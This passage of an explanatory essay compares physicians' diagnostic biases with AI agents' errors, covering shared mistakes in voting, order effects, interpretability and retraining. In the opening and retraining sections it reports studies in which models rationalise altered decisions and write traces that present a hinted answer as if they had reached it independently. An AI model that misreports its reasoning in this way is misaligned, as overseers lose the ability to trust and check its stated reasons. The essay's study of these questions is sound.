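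A model's reasoning can omit a hint and still be accurate in what it does say. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can be faithful, and notes that a model may mention a hint during a final check even though the hint had no influence. But a stated reason can come after the decision it is supposed to explain. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less likely to call a tool. In most cases the reasoning grew longer, as the model either resisted the change or rationalised it.

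Physicians' accounts of their judgments can also leave out what influenced them. In van Sassen and colleagues' experiment, the supervisors' feedback gave little sign that the outcome had influenced their scores. Such omissions are hard to measure in individual physicians, because a physician can't see the same case with and without a hint, each time as if for the first time.

Hindsight bias can also distort an account that a physician gives from memory after a bad outcome. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* describes a Spanish study designed to reduce this distortion. For each patient with breathlessness, the physician writes down a first impression, the three most likely diagnoses and any fatigue or overwork, then later records the confirmed diagnosis. These notes still include only what physicians notice about their own thinking.

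A trace has advantages over a physician's later account of a diagnosis. The agent writes it before anyone knows the outcome, and it doesn't fade as memory does. Unlike the physician's account, the trace also helps produce the answer, since each new word depends on the words before it. When a reviewer doubts a stated reason, a developer can rerun the agent without the suspected influence.

### Second opinions that share the same mistakes

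A second opinion is valuable if the second adviser would make different mistakes. Shen and Yao give a simple condition for when taking more votes helps. On a given question,

margin = p − κ(1 − p)

where p is the share of votes for the right answer and κ here is the share of the wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. If votes are independent and the margin is positive, adding more makes the right answer more likely to win. If it is negative, more votes make the popular wrong answer more likely to win.

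Suppose an agent finds the true cause of an outage in 40% of its runs and blames a memory leak in 90% of the others. The true cause's margin over the leak is 0.40 − 0.90 × 0.60 = −0.14, so a vote among a hundred runs would almost certainly choose the leak. A panel of different models might also cast 40% of its votes for the true cause, but only half of its wrong votes for the leak. The margin would then be 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10, and voting would help.

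Repeated runs of one model often make the same mistake. Shen and Yao found that when a majority vote among 20 samples was wrong, the wrong samples tended to give the same answer, and on many questions all of them did. Asking the model to judge between its own answers was no better. When Qwen3-8B's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final one, it chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer in 0% of cases on one test and 6.7% on another.

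Different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses 2,485 pairs of models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often, and more accurate models also agreed more. A second opinion from another company's model may therefore be less independent than a developer expects.

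*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on questions models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which one.

Other models can still help. Shen and Yao consulted three outside models only when the main model changed its answer while reasoning, and didn't show them either answer. This raised average accuracy over seven tests by 3.05 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 2.45 for one with 8 billion. Some of the outside models were much larger, so part of the gain may have come from their greater ability rather than their independence. Hiding the earlier answers is still sensible, because an adviser who sees a proposed diagnosis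 tends to move towards it, which contributes to diagnosis momentum in hospitals.

Asking for the answer in a different formal language makes a smaller difference. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examined pairs of formal descriptions of what a program should do. When both descriptions in a pair were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25% of the time if they were in the same language and 22% of the time if they were in different languages. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 10% to 6%.

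A developer can measure shared mistakes on past incidents with the formula in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026):

overlap = pairs with the same wrong answer / pairs with at least one wrong answer

If at least one of two agents is wrong on 40 of 100 outages, and both blame the same wrong cause on 25, the overlap is 25/40, or about 0.63. The second agent would then agree with the first in most of the cases where the first is wrong. Physicians' errors aren't independent either, because physicians share textbooks and often read the same chart, but two physicians differ more than two copies of one model do.

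### What a developer can do that a hospital can't

Besides replaying a run, a developer can show the same evidence to many fresh copies of an agent in different orders and average their answers, which no physician could do. Wu and colleagues calculate that the order effect remaining after k random orders is at most about

0.5 / √k

on a scale of probability from 0 to 1. That is 0.10 for 25 orders and 0.05 for 100. This works only for evidence that the agent has already gathered. If an early finding led the agent to skip the change log, the log will be missing from every order.

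Researchers can also look inside a model for the cause of a misjudgment. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* ranks internal connections by how much they contribute to the anchoring effect. Researchers can find such a connection without knowing how to change it safely, but they have no comparable way to trace a diagnosis through a physician's brain.

Retraining a model can make it less accurate. Shen and Yao trained the smaller Qwen model on its own correct answers, and its accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points on five of six tests and rose by 3 points on the sixth. Retraining can also change how openly a model reports its reasons. Dhoot and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3 from successive stages of training, which its developers publish. After one stage, the model's traces often included the right answer, an acknowledgement that it conflicted with the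 hint, and a statement that the model was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, its traces were more likely to justify the hinted answer as if the model had reached it independently. A team that retrains an agent should therefore check again how far the agent's traces can be trusted.

The largest practical difference is scale. A hospital that introduces a checklist has to persuade each physician to use it, and some won't. A developer can change the instructions for every copy of an agent at once, so the change immediately affects every run, for better or worse. If it makes the agent too cautious, no colleague with different habits is there to notice. Trying a change on a small share of runs first is safer.

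### Medical terms as descriptions and as explanations

"Premature closure" can describe what an agent did or explain why it did it. Using the term as an explanation implies that the agent stopped for the reasons a physician would and that a physician's remedy should help. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) warns that similar behaviour in people and models is not evidence of equivalent underlying processes. Most of the differences between physicians and models undermine the term as an explanation but not as a description.

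| Point of comparison | Effect on the terms as descriptions | Effect on the terms as explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Small, though models sometimes overreact to new evidence instead of anchoring | Large: fatigue and memory load don't carry over, and rewarded guessing and left-to-right processing take their place |
| Slowing down | None | Large: hurry is a poor explanation if more reasoning often leaves the answer unchanged |
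| Stated reasoning | Large for anchoring and confirmation bias, which depend on what the agent wrote; small for unopened logs and missing checks | Large: a stated reason may not be the real one |
| Second opinions | Small, but ten runs with the same error are not ten independent examples | Moderate: agreement between copies doesn't confirm a proposed cause |
| Control over agents | None | Helpful: developers can test a proposed cause directly |

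Physicians lack the advantage in the last row, which is partly why the dispute over bias and missing knowledge is still unresolved. A developer who suspects that an early alert misled an agent can move the alert to the end, run the agent again and count how often it still blames the leak. Until someone has run that test, an incident report should use "anchoring" only to describe what the agent did with the evidence, and leave the cause open.
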